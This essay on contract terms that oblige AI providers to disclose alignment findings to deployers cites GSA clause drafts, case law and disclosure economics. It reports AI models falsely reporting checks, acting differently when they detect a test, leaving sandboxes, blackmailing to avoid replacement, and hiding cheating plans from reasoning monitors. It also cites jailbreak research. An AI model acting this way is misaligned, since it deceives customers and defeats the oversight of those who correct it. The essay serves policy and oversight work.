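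None of these reporting duties requires the provider to tell its customers. The EU's rules for high-risk systems come closer, because a company that has reason to think its system no longer complies with the AI Act must correct it and, where applicable, inform deployers. This could cover a later finding about an unchanged product. But the duty falls on the company that built the system, which may not know what the model's provider has discovered. The home insurer's claims agent is also probably not high-risk, in which case these rules would not cover it.

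A deployer can ask to receive a copy of any incident report about the model it uses when the authority does. This adds little work because the provider has already written the report, though it may need to remove other customers' details and information useful to attackers. These reports would not cover ordinary misconduct, which needs its own clause.

### A clause for later findings

The insurer could add these terms to the order form that contains its document and testing rights.

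> (1) The Provider must notify the Customer of any later finding about a model version the Customer uses, whether or not the model has changed. (2) A later finding is a result or observation, from any source, about a behaviour named in the alignment report, which a competent person could repeat or check against records. It must also reveal something the report did not mention, show that the behaviour occurs at least twice as often as reported or in a more serious form, or give good reason to doubt a reported test. (3) The Provider knows of a finding when anyone in the teams that test, train, monitor or approve its models knows of it. (4) The Provider must give notice within ten business days, or within three days if it has restricted its own use of the model because of the finding. It must state how confident it is in the finding and what precautions it recommends. (5) A notice is not an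 admission of breach. Every six months, the Provider must describe how it has searched for later findings, even if it has none to report.

Real cases help to show where this wording works and where it fails.

| Case | Does the clause require notice? |
|---|---|
| An outsider shows that Fable 5.2 cheats less when told it is in a benchmark | Yes, once a relevant team knows, because it casts doubt on other tests |
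| A new test finds that Mythos 5.2 leaves its sandbox in 3.3% of scenarios, where the report gave 3.1% | No |
| Anthropic discovers that an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into a real system | Unclear, because customers use only the released version |
| Expert testers feel that a new GPT-4o is slightly off | No, because there is nothing yet to repeat or check |

The Opus 4.6 case shows a drafting error in line 1, which should also cover earlier versions whose results a reasonable developer would consider, as the insurer's document clause does. The GPT-4o case is harder to fix because the testers were right but had only a hunch. The insurer would probably have to accept this gap and rely on its own tests of the new version.

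The words "or check against records" cover rare faults. If a model breaks a rule once in 100,000 runs, the fault may be impossible to reproduce, but a transcript can show that it happened. The doubling test compares each new result with the last figure the customer received, so that a rate cannot rise from 1% to 4% in small steps without notice. In a small sample, a doubling may be due to chance, and the provider can say so in its statement of confidence.

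#### Whose knowledge counts, and how certain it must be

Line 3 identifies teams by their work and not by department, because the provider could otherwise avoid disclosing findings to the deployer by moving the relevant researchers into a team with another name. The insurer could accept the same compromise in its document clause. Line 3 does not cover what the provider ought to have known, since that standard would invite long disputes about research the provider never did. BSA proposed a similar "actual knowledge" test for contractors that rely on other companies' compliance documents.

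BSA also asked GSA to start its 72-hour reporting clock only once a reportable incident has been confirmed, not when someone first detects an anomaly. That is reasonable if every notice triggers a formal investigation. It works less well for later findings, because a customer can often take a simple precaution while the provider is still checking.

Suppose the provider suspects that the agent makes false reports and needs 30 days to confirm it. If the suspicion is correct, the insurer is losing $5,000 a day, which it could prevent with extra checks that cost $1,000 a day. The checks are worth starting if the suspicion is more than 20% likely to be correct. At 40%, waiting for confirmation costs the insurer $60,000 on average, against $30,000 for the checks. At 5%, waiting costs only $7,500 on average. The insurer can make this calculation only if the notice indicates how confident the provider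 is.

Notices need not be burdensome to deliver. BSA wanted contractors to be able to use release notes or a trust portal instead of individual letters. This makes sense for a finding that affects every customer, provided the portal also sends an alert. It would also help customers who buy through a cloud platform, since the provider may not have their contact details.

#### Whether providers would look less

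A provider that must report what it finds has some reason not to investigate. Line 5 reduces this incentive in two ways. The provider does not admit a breach by giving notice, so honest reporting is less risky, and if it stops searching, it has to tell its customers so twice a year. The insurer could also require the provider to rerun the tests in the alignment report every six months on any version it still sells, though the provider could still avoid devising new tests.

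## What makes a disclosure promise enforceable

Suppose the home insurer's order form contains the document clause, and the provider breaks it. In March, a researcher at the provider finds that in 20 of 1,000 long tasks the model reported checks it never made, and describes the result in an internal memo. In May, the provider gives the insurer an alignment report that omits the result. The insurer signs in June, and over the next year its agent pays claims that the policies exclude.

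The insurer can act on this only if the company that has the memo made the promise and the promise covers a result that went missing in this way. The contract must also attach a worthwhile consequence to the breach, and the insurer must find out that the memo exists.

### The company that has the finding

Under the rule of privity in English and American law, a contract normally binds only its parties. If the integrator alone had promised disclosure, it would have no memo to hand over and probably no right to demand one from the developer. M-26-04 acknowledges this dependence on the developer's cooperation, and Vought adds that sources closer to the developer generally have more information.

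One response is to make the seller responsible for the developer's compliance. GSA's March draft held the contractor responsible for any "Service Provider", meaning any company that directly or indirectly provided, operated or licensed the AI system but was not a party to the contract. *GSA's New AI Clause*, an alert from the law firm Baker Botts, gives the example of a 200-person company selling a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have had to vouch for its AI provider's compliance with every provision, although its only contract with that provider was a click-through agreement it could not negotiate. According to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, the contractor's responsibility extended to models it did not control.

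A rule that makes the seller liable gives the agency someone to hold responsible, but it doesn't get the finding disclosed. It might help earlier, by giving the seller a reason to choose a provider that answers questions. But a small seller may have no such provider to choose, and may be unable to pay for a large loss.

The June draft relied on flow-down, a contractor's duty to pass contract terms on to its suppliers. It divided the supply chain into four roles, from developer to service provider, and set separate terms for each. Instead of passing the terms on, a contractor could obtain an attestation, the supplier's statement that it had implemented the requirements. Letson and colleagues warned that this option relies heavily on other companies' statements being accurate and complete. Pullin and colleagues pointed out that some AI providers have no contract with the government and may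 not know they are supporting a federal contract. PSC (2026), a government contractors' trade association, called the flow-down duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models.

GSA dropped the four roles from the final clause. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, contractors must pass the clause on to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor a model processing government data, but a company counts as a subcontractor only if it handles that data itself. Bruce Andrews of the chipmaker Nvidia had argued for this approach over the summer, writing in a comment that Will quotes, "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." But the researcher in the insurer's case found the fault by running the provider's own tests, which used no customer's data.

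Even a successful flow-down usually gives the deployer only an indirect claim, in which the deployer can sue the integrator and the integrator can sue the provider. To enforce the provider's disclosure promises directly, the deployer needs a sentence in the integrator's contract with the provider that gives it that right, similar to Black Forest Labs' right to enforce Microsoft's terms. The English construction industry uses collateral warranties for a similar purpose. In a collateral warranty, a subcontractor makes a direct promise to a building's owner, who hired only the main contractor.

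The home insurer is better placed than many deployers because it already has a contract with the company that has the memo. If it had bought a finished claims product, it should at least ask the vendor for the developer's original documents. For model retirements, Zava similarly recommends asking to see the upstream notice alongside the contractor's migration dates. The original also shows how long the vendor held the information before passing it on.

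### Conflicts with the standard terms

Even a promise that binds the right company can be overridden by a conflicting document. To prevent this, GSA's clause overrides conflicting commercial terms. The March draft did so by treating the clause as part of the schedule of supplies and services, which ranks first among the documents in a standard federal contract for commercial products.

A precedence clause settles conflicts only between parties that have agreed to it. Suppose an agency's contract requires a contractor to disclose a model's cheating rate, but the contractor's agreement with SpaceXSI makes performance information confidential. The agency's clause prevails against the contractor, but SpaceXSI never accepted it, so the contractor has to break one of the contracts. Before signing, a deployer should ask its integrator whether any supplier's terms would prevent the integrator from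 keeping its promises.

The parties can also later agree to drop a promise. GSA's March draft let them revise the paragraph on model changes for an individual order, though not the paragraph on documentation. An official in a hurry could have waived the notice period to get an order signed. In the June draft, any adjustment needed the contracting officer's written authorisation, according to Pullin and colleagues. A private company can similarly protect itself by naming the one or two people who may waive a disclosure term.

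### How hard the provider has to look

Providers often resist absolute promises and offer to make an effort instead. The wording can change a lot during negotiations, as it did in GSA's drafts. The March draft required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to keep a model truthful and politically neutral. The June draft required them to "ensure" it. Pullin and colleagues explained that a contractor could then no longer excuse a failure by pointing to its AI provider's commercial practices. The final clause required only "reasonable efforts" for accuracy and added "best efforts" for vetting subcontractors.

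None of these phrases governed the disclosure of alignment findings, but drafters could use them in a duty to disclose such findings. The table applies them, along with some common alternatives, to two versions of the missing-memo case: one in which the memo never reached the people who wrote the alignment report, and one in which an executive deleted the result from a draft.

| The provider must disclose | Nobody passed the memo on | An executive deleted the result |
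|---|---|---|
| What it finds with reasonable efforts | Probably no breach, if it asked every relevant team for results | Breach |
| What it finds with best efforts | Breach, if an obvious further step would have found the memo | Breach |
| What named executives know | No breach | Breach only if that executive is on the list |
| What its testing and training teams know | Breach, because the researcher belongs to one | Breach |
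| Every result that exists | Breach | Breach |

The difference between reasonable and best efforts depends on the court. In *Rhodia v Huntsman* (2007), the English High Court suggested that "reasonable endeavours" probably requires one reasonable course of action and "best endeavours" all of them. In *Williams v Energy Transfer* (2017), Delaware's Supreme Court read two differently worded efforts clauses as both requiring all reasonable steps. A deployer would do better to specify the steps, for example by requiring the provider to ask each team in writing, search its test records for the behaviours named in the contract, and have a senior employee sign the result.

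Vague standards can also harm the provider. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Will that the final GSA wording still left officials a little room to compel a vendor to act.

A disclosure promise limited by the words "to our knowledge" can mean very little if the people whose knowledge counts never read research memos. Britain's Insurance Act 2015, which an insurer's lawyers will know, sets a better standard. A business buying insurance must disclose what its senior management and the people responsible for its insurance know, as well as what a reasonable search of the information available to it would have revealed. A provider with that duty could not plead ignorance of a memo that a simple search would have found.

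An absolute duty to disclose would give the insurer the strongest claim, since it would not have to show that anyone was careless. But the provider would be liable for failing to disclose even findings in a forgotten spreadsheet, so it would probably refuse, charge for the risk, or discourage its researchers from writing things down. For most deployers, the best realistic standard covers what the relevant teams know plus what a reasonable search would find. This standard would include the memo in both versions of the facts.

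### What happens after a breach

M-26-04 instructs agencies to state in the contract that its transparency requirements are "material to eligibility and payment", to support termination for default if a vendor refuses to correct a failure. An agency can usually end a federal contract for its own convenience, but it then pays for the work done and some of the vendor's costs of ending the work. If it terminates for default instead, it can generally charge the vendor for the extra cost of a replacement, and the default can count against the vendor in later competitions.

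The instruction would do little about the missing memo. It makes the listed documents material, but a vendor could still satisfy it with a system card that omits an important result. Termination is also meant for vendors that refuse to take corrective action. A vendor that hands over the memo when asked has arguably corrected the failure, even though the agency may have relied on the incomplete card for a year. A private contract should make the completeness of the report material and let the customer terminate even if the provider later supplies the missing result.

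#### The False Claims Act

A statement that a term is material to payment could matter under the False Claims Act, a federal law that Vought does not mention. Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for government money, or causes someone else to make one, is liable for up to three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard of the truth, so deleting a result might meet that standard, but honestly overlooking a memo probably would not.

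In *Universal Health Services v Escobar* (2016), the US Supreme Court held that calling a requirement material is relevant but not decisive, and that the government's actual conduct matters too. If agencies learn that a system card omitted a finding and keep paying in full, the vendor has strong evidence that the omission was not material.

The False Claims Act can also apply to a company that has no contract with the government. In *United States v Bornstein* (1976), the Supreme Court applied it to a subcontractor that supplied falsely marked radio tubes to the main contractor. By the same logic, a developer that knowingly gave a reseller a false alignment report for a federal sale could be liable. The home insurer cannot use the act because it is not spending federal money.

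#### Suspension, caps and the insurer's terms

GSA's final clause lets the government suspend use of a model at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the contractor satisfactorily addressed performance issues. With the broader right, an agency can stop using a model before resolving whether the contractor breached the contract. An API customer can usually stop sending requests at any time, but it needs relief from any minimum fees while it investigates.

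If an agency ends the contract for cause, the contractor may also owe the costs of decommissioning, which means shutting the system down and removing it. The March draft set no limit on these costs. The June draft left the contracting officer to fill in a percentage, and the contractor would have owed the costs only if it had failed to fix the problem after written notice, according to Letson and colleagues. The final clause, as Will reported, caps them at 25% of the affected order, or $500,000 on a $2 million order.

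Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXSI normally cap their liability at a year's fees. If that $2 million order ran for two years with fees spread evenly, the commercial cap would be $1 million. This is higher than GSA's cap, but it has to cover almost every claim the customer makes, whereas GSA's cap limits only one kind of cost.

A cap on damages may not apply if the provider acted deliberately. In *New England Country Foods v VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the Supreme Court of California held that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury, although it can limit them for a pure breach of contract. If California law governed the insurer's contract and an executive had deleted the result to deceive customers, the insurer could argue that the cap did not apply. If someone had merely forgotten a memo, the cap would still apply.

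The insurer could therefore add a term like this one:

> The completeness of the alignment report is material to this agreement. If the report omits a result it should contain, the Provider shall supply that result within three business days of learning of the omission. The Customer may suspend use and payment, end the agreement without charge, and recover its resulting losses up to five times the annual fees.

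With fees of $300,000 a year, the higher cap would be $1.5 million. That is far less than the $7 million the insurer could lose, but providers are more likely to accept a multiple of fees than unlimited liability. The duty to supply the missing result may be worth more than the money, because the insurer can use the result to stop further losses. English and American courts can order a party to keep such a promise where money would be inadequate, though they have discretion to refuse.

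To recover damages, the insurer must also prove what it would have done with the information. The provider will argue that the insurer would have bought the model anyway. Before signing, the insurer should therefore record which results would lead it to refuse the model or add a check. It could also negotiate a fixed payment for each day a report is late, so that it doesn't have to prove its loss. In California, such a term between businesses is generally valid unless it was unreasonable when they agreed to it. English courts enforce it unless the sum is out of all proportion to the insurer's legitimate interest in receiving the report on time.

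### Liability without a disclosure clause

If the insurer had signed the provider's standard terms unchanged, it would have to rely on the general law, which usually lets sellers stay silent. A California appeal court listed the main exceptions in *LiMandri v Judkins* (1997). Silence can amount to fraud if the seller owes the buyer a special duty of loyalty, has exclusive knowledge of an important fact, actively conceals such a fact, or tells a half-truth by disclosing some facts and suppressing others.

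Suppose the provider had truthfully told the insurer that the model made false reports in 0.1% of standard tests, without mentioning that it had also seen a rate of 2% in long tasks. The insurer would have a plausible half-truth claim. It could also argue that only the provider knew about the memo. The insurer would still have to prove that the provider intended to deceive, so carelessness would not be enough.

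English law gives more protection to a buyer who asked a question. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, a party that made a false statement before the contract can owe damages unless it proves that it reasonably believed the statement until signing. This can include a statement that became false before signing. In *First Tower Trustees v CDS* (2018), a landlord told a prospective tenant that it knew of no environmental problems, then received a warning about asbestos and did not correct its answer. The lease included a clause stating that the tenant had not relied on anything the landlord said. The Court of Appeal found the clause unreasonable, refused to enforce it, and ruled for the tenant.

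The insurer could be in a very similar position. If the provider wrote in February that it had seen no false reports, the researcher's discovery in March made that answer untrue, and the provider should have corrected it before June. An English court might view a disclaimer differently if two large companies had negotiated it carefully.

New York courts give more weight to what the buyer signed. A general entire-agreement clause does not normally defeat a claim for fraud. But under *Danann Realty v Harris* (1959), a buyer that specifically disclaims reliance on statements about a subject usually cannot complain later that those statements were lies. An exception covers facts that only the seller could know, which would seem to fit an internal memo. Courts are reluctant to apply it, however, when an experienced company had reason to worry and could have demanded a warranty. The insurer should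 delete any sentence disclaiming its reliance on what the provider said about the model's behaviour.

#### Deceptive marketing

Public authorities can act on misleading claims without a contract. In September 2024 the attorney general of Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals an AI product that summarised patients' records. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, which the attorney general alleged was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but it agreed to explain how it calculated such figures and to tell customers about its products' known or reasonably knowable risks. It therefore owed the hospitals disclosures that they had not negotiated.

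The US Federal Trade Commission obtained a different remedy in November 2024 from Evolv Technologies, a maker of AI security scanners. The commission alleged that Evolv had overstated how well its scanners detected weapons. The settlement let certain schools cancel contracts that would otherwise have bound them for years.

Both cases concerned a seller's marketing claims, and neither involved a withheld alignment finding. A deployer also cannot count on an authority to take up its complaint, and may be unable to sue under the same laws. Private companies cannot enforce the Federal Trade Commission Act, and the Texas consumer statute excludes business customers with assets of $25 million or more, which would rule out most insurers.

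### Proving that a finding existed

The insurer will eventually notice the wrong payments. These payments prove that the agent failed, but not that anyone at the provider had seen the model do the same thing before the insurer signed the contract.

Low odds of discovery weaken every remedy. Suppose the provider expects to lose a $300,000 contract if it discloses the result, and puts the chance that the insurer will ever learn of the memo at 10%. With liability capped at $300,000, concealment costs the provider $30,000 on average. The cap would have to be $3 million for that average cost to equal the value of the contract. This calculation leaves out the provider's reputation and its employees' honesty, which probably restrain it more than the contract does. Even so, the insurer should use some of its bargaining power to get terms that make concealment easier to discover and prove.

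Sometimes the evidence becomes public. A system card for a later model may mention that an earlier version had the same fault, and news reports may reveal dates. OpenAI apparently knew about its agents' takeover of the German-language wiki for months before the public did. A customer that signed with the company during those months would have a date to cite in a claim.

A lawsuit can also uncover internal documents, since American courts let each side demand relevant records from the other. But in federal court, a company alleging fraud must describe the fraud in some detail at the outset, and an insurer that has never heard of the memo may be unable to do that. A claim for breach of a disclosure clause is usually easier to start because it does not require an allegation of fraud.

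An attestation is the easiest protection to obtain, although it will not reveal a memo that everyone has forgotten. Under GSA's final clause, a contractor can use attestations from subcontractors as part of its evidence of compliance. For alignment findings, a named executive could state that each relevant team had confirmed that the report was complete. The executive then has a personal reason to ask the teams, and the insurer can rely on a specific statement if the teams' answer was false.

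An auditor could look for missing results if the provider registered each test before running it. Similarly, American law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to register them soon after enrolling the first patient, which lets outsiders notice when results never appear.

Suppose the register lists 400 tests and the provider has left eight relevant ones out of its report. An auditor who checks 50 entries at random has about a 66% chance of picking at least one of the eight. If only one result is missing, the chance falls to 12.5%, so the auditor should first search the register for the behaviours named in the contract. Neither method would find an informal experiment that nobody registered. The contract should also require the provider to keep its test records for several years and to bear the burden of proof if it destroys them.

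A confidentiality agreement will probably forbid the researcher who wrote the memo from telling the insurer. California's SB 53 protects certain employees of frontier developers who report serious dangers involving catastrophic risk or a violation of that law, but only if they report to the authorities or to people inside the company. The False Claims Act offers more encouragement where federal money is involved, because a person who brings a successful case on the government's behalf usually receives 15 to 30% of the recovery.

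A private contract can give staff a narrower route for reporting omitted results. The provider could promise the insurer that it will let staff report them to the independent auditor and won't punish anyone who does. The researcher might be unable to enforce that promise because they are not a party to the contract, but the insurer could treat any retaliation as a breach.

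## Why providers limit what they disclose

Providers have commercial reasons to disclose less than they know, although the provider that left the memo out of the insurer's alignment report may just have been careless. A buyer that understands those reasons can often find a request the provider will accept.

### When silence is a bad sign

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an argument implying that buyers don't need a rule that makes sellers disclose. Suppose that every seller knows the quality of its product and can prove it for free. Sellers may stay silent but cannot lie. Quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect.

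If every seller stayed silent, the price would be 50. Any seller with a quality above 50 would gain by proving it, since a seller at 90, for example, could then charge 90. Buyers would then expect silent sellers to average 25, so sellers between 25 and 50 would disclose too. This continues until only the worst seller has nothing to gain by disclosing. By this reasoning, a provider whose model rarely cheats will publish the rate, and the insurer can assume the worst about any provider that doesn't.

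The argument breaks down if disclosure costs the seller something, as Boyan Jovanovic (1982) and Robert Verrecchia (1983) showed. Call the cost c, and suppose that sellers below some quality t stay silent. Their average quality is t/2, so buyers pay them t/2. A seller at exactly t must do equally well either way:

t − c = t/2, and therefore t = 2c.

| Cost of disclosure | Who stays silent | Price a silent seller gets |
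|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only the very worst | 0 |
| 10 | Sellers below 20 | 10 |
| 30 | Sellers below 60 | 30 |
| 50 | Everyone | 50 |

When disclosure costs 30, a seller with a quality of 55 is better than average but says nothing, because it gets 30 by staying silent and would keep only 25 after disclosing. Buyers therefore can't treat its silence as proof of a serious fault, and they can't tell this seller from one with a quality of 5.

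Jovanovic's model is also an argument against disclosure duties. In the model, sellers already disclose more than is socially useful, because disclosure costs money and only changes who gets the higher price. This objection is partly persuasive if buyers would use the product in the same way whatever they learned. But the home insurer would refuse a bad model or add a check, so disclosure would prevent losses.

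Ronald Dye (1985) found that sellers may also stay silent because buyers don't know whether they have anything to disclose. This applies even when disclosure is free. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a quarter of sellers have never tested their products while the rest know their quality. Sellers that know they are below about 33 will stay silent. They make up another quarter of all sellers and average about 17. Buyers cannot distinguish them from the untested sellers, who average 50, so they expect a silent seller's quality to be about 33, the average of the two groups combined. A seller below that figure therefore gains nothing by disclosing.

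A provider can withhold a test result unnoticed if buyers don't know it ran the test. If it has to list the tests it ran, buyers who see that it tested for false reports will wonder why it hasn't given them the result.

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), George Akerlof considered sellers that cannot prove quality. Buyers of used cars pay an average price, owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, and the average quality of the cars still on sale falls. Kaltenpoth and Müller (2025), in *Getting in Contract with Large Language Models*, apply this reasoning to organisations choosing a language model. They recommend that buyers compare benchmark results, read model cards as signals of alignment, and screen candidates with adversarial attacks. Their conceptual analysis treats the model as the party with hidden characteristics, which leaves out the provider's commercial interests. A provider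 that cannot prove quality would probably stay in the market, unlike the owners of good cars, and cut back on alignment work that customers cannot see and will not pay for.

### What disclosure costs a provider

#### Help to rivals

In *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI gave "competitive advantage" as one of its reasons for hiding the raw reasoning of its o1 model. The concern is realistic. For *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues trained an open-weight model on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. With a simple method for making it reason longer, the model beat an early version of o1 on competition mathematics by up to 27%.

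Providers also have a public-interest reason to hide reasoning traces. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalised a model during training for writing about its plans to cheat. The model often kept cheating but stopped writing about it. If every customer could read the traces, a provider would be tempted to train its models to write more presentable ones, and could lose useful evidence of misbehaviour.

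BSA asked GSA to rule out any duty to disclose chain-of-thought (reasoning traces), "proprietary internal reasoning" or the internal mechanics of a model. BSA would instead accept audit records good enough for the government to investigate, secure and troubleshoot its own use of the model. Neither these records nor the summary of an agent's steps in GSA's clause would show whether the model had recognised a test.

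In its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of government contractors, objects to a wider set of disclosures. It says developers do not share a model's architecture, the origin of its training data or their internal testing methods with downstream customers. A rival could learn something from a complete set of tests, but it would learn almost nothing about how to build a model from knowing that another company's model makes false reports in 2% of long tasks.

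#### Liability for what the provider knows

A record of a fault can make a later lawsuit more expensive. In *Grimshaw v Ford Motor Co* (1981), a California appeal court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over a fire in a Ford Pinto. The evidence included crash tests that had shown Ford how vulnerable the fuel tank was.

Companies that sell to the US government also worry about liability under the False Claims Act. In its alert on GSA's March draft, the law firm Baker Botts cited *Schutte v SuperValu* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that fault under the act depends on what the defendant actually believed. An internal test report is good evidence of what a company believed. Baker Botts also noted that whistleblowers brought 1,297 new cases under the act in the 2025 fiscal year.

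These risks give a company's lawyers a reason to discourage testing, or at least to keep researchers from writing down what they find. They are a weaker reason to hide a finding that already exists, because a customer that knew about a fault and deployed the model anyway will have a harder time claiming damages. However, customers who lost money before the disclosure could learn from it that they have a case.

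#### Looking worse for testing more

Suppose two models both make false reports in 2% of long tasks. One provider runs 1,000 trials and reports 20 failures. The other runs only 30 trials, which gives it a 55% chance of seeing no failures, and reports none. A buyer that compares only the failures reported will choose the second provider, even though it tested less and its model is no more reliable.

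Anthropic had a similar experience in May 2025, when its system card for Claude Opus 4 described a test in which the model tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. Many news reports treated this as a story about Claude. The following month, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* reported tests of 16 models from several companies. In one version of the scenario, Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta each did so in 80%. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the problem was widespread, but it also published its code so that others could check the results.

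A buyer can remove much of this penalty by comparing the highest failure rate that is plausible given each provider's data. That rate is about 3% for the provider with 20 failures in 1,000 trials and about 10% for the one with no failures in 30 trials, so the more thorough tester ranks better.

#### Help to attackers

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues computed strings of text that made open-weight models comply with requests they would normally refuse. Some of the same strings also worked on commercial chatbots whose internals the researchers could not see. Kaltenpoth and Müller cite this work as a tool for buyers to screen models, but attackers can use it too. Publishing the details of an attack on one model may also put another provider's customers at risk.

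This is a good reason to delay the details, but not to keep customers uninformed indefinitely. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally gives the responsible company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. A contract could let the provider withhold the wording of an attack for the same period, while requiring it to tell customers immediately what to restrict. The analogy isn't exact, because a software flaw usually has a definite fix, whereas further training may only make an attack on a model less likely to work.

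#### Answering every customer

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement said that large providers do not write a separate attestation for each contract. It wanted contractors to be able to rely on documents that providers already publish, such as security certifications. BSA proposed a standard attestation form.

Disclosure takes a lot of staff time only if the provider replies to each customer individually. If 10,000 customers each send a questionnaire that takes five hours to answer, the provider needs 50,000 hours, or about 25 full-time employees for a year. A shared alignment report that takes 500 hours to write works out to three minutes per customer.

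Reporting every change to a model is more difficult. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small and medium-sized software companies, objected that GSA's June draft defined a material change as any modification that "could affect" a system's trustworthiness, security or operational integrity. Developers may update each component of a modern system several times a day, and automated tools change some several times an hour. Requiring notice only of measured changes in named behaviours would avoid nearly all of this reporting.

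#### Which costs are also public reasons

Some of these disadvantages affect only the provider, but others also affect the public, and a buyer should be more willing to make concessions on those.

| Cost to the provider | Is there a public reason to withhold? | What it could justify keeping back |
|---|---|---|
| Help to rivals | Partly, because secrecy rewards research and may keep reasoning traces informative | Training methods and most raw traces |
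| Liability | Only as far as heavy liability discourages testing | Very little, though it may justify a limit on damages |
| Unfavourable comparison | No | Nothing |
| Help to attackers | Yes, especially until there is a fix | The details of the attack |
| Answering every customer | Slightly, because it takes up specialists' time | Individual replies to questions that a shared report answers |

### How providers have behaved

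*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the broadest measure of what AI companies publish, scored 13 companies on 100 one-point indicators. These cover subjects such as training data, computing power, a model's risks and its use after release. IBM scored highest with 95, followed by Writer with 72. Midjourney and xAI scored lowest, with 14 each.

Five of the 13 companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, and they scored between 31 (Meta) and 46 (Anthropic). The researchers suggest that such companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but have little incentive to lead. One would expect this if disclosure has drawbacks and its benefits soon stop growing.

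Meta's score had been 60 the year before, and Mistral AI's fell from 55 to 18. The index's questions changed between editions, so these falls are only a rough guide to either company's conduct. But Meta also released its Llama 4 models without the kind of technical report it had published for earlier Llama models.

The index is a poor measure of how much providers disclose about alignment findings, because most of its 100 points are for other information. Anthropic scored less than half as much as IBM, although its system cards describe its models' misbehaviour in detail.

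#### Industry comments on the GSA clause

Companies put their objections to the GSA drafts on the public record. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft. Palantir, which sells software that runs other companies' models, asked GSA to withdraw the proposal, calling it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for every aspect of how another company's AI behaves.

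GSA accepted many of the requests. Robles (2026) confirmed in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* that the final language included changes industry groups had sought. The table compares some of the main requests with the result.

| Request | Final clause |
|---|---|
| A duty to make reasonable efforts, not a guarantee of truthful answers (Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement) | Reasonable efforts |
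| No duty to report every minor breach of the clause within 72 hours (BSA) | Only material violations |
| A standard limit on decommissioning costs (Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement) | 25% of the affected order |
| Notice of government tests, and a limit on how often they take place (BSA) | The government keeps a broad right to test |
| A description of the government's tests when the contract begins (Association for Competitive Technology) | No such duty in published accounts of the clause |
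| A cure period before termination (Association for Competitive Technology) | The government can suspend use at any time |

Companies won most of their concessions on liability and on who has to comply. The government kept several of the terms that give it information, including its testing right, the seven-day notice of weakened safeguards and, as Will reported, access to some documentation and testing methods on request. A private buyer might likewise get a fuller alignment report by offering a lower liability cap.

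These comments are advocacy, and the commenters had strong reason to overstate the costs. Will noted that four civil-society groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, had also criticised the political-neutrality rules. Most of the complaints concerned data ownership, ideology or responsibility for other companies' models, so they are weak evidence of how providers would respond to a narrow request for a cheating rate.

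The Coalition proposed a "safe harbor" for contractors whose AI provider refused to hand over proprietary information. This would be fair to a small reseller, but it would make disclosure less likely by removing any pressure on the provider, because a refusal would have no consequences for anyone selling its model. The Coalition also proposed a better alternative, in which GSA would negotiate government terms with the leading AI developers itself and publish a list of those it had accepted. The developers would then deal directly with a very large buyer and have to answer its questions only once.

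Some providers have endorsed part of the case for disclosure. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were among more than 230 companies that signed a letter defending open-weight models in July 2026. According to Will, the letter warned that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. That risk is also a reason for the makers of closed models to tell customers what they find.

#### The dismissals at OpenAI

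On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for breaking its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three disputed this, accused the company of putting its interests before safety, and feared that its messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

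Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts which is right. Either way, a researcher with an awkward result may now be less sure whom it is safe to tell. A provider could reduce that uncertainty by stating in writing which outside evaluators its staff may talk to and what they may discuss.

### Reasons to disclose more

In the simple model, rewards for disclosure reduce its net cost. If disclosure costs the seller 30 but brings other benefits worth 20, the net cost is 10, and the threshold below which sellers stay silent falls from 60 to 20.

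Disclosure can also earn customers' trust. Anthropic disclosed that about half of its computer-use training exercises had rewarded or allowed cheating, although neither its commercial terms nor California's law on catastrophic risk clearly required that much detail. Volunteering a fault gives customers some reason to believe a company's more favourable claims. Outside testers such as Gray Swan now publish their own results, so a company may also expect the fault to come out anyway and prefer to explain it first.

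Gray Swan's results partly fit Grossman and Milgrom's prediction. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose newest models were among those that cheated least, both publish long system cards. But Google publishes model cards too, and one of its models cheated most. The comparison also covers very few companies, and a large safety staff could explain both the detailed documents and the better behaviour.

Liability insurers could also add pressure. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. A business whose general policy contains such an exclusion may need separate cover. Armilla, which arranges AI insurance through underwriters at Lloyd's of London, assesses a model before covering it.

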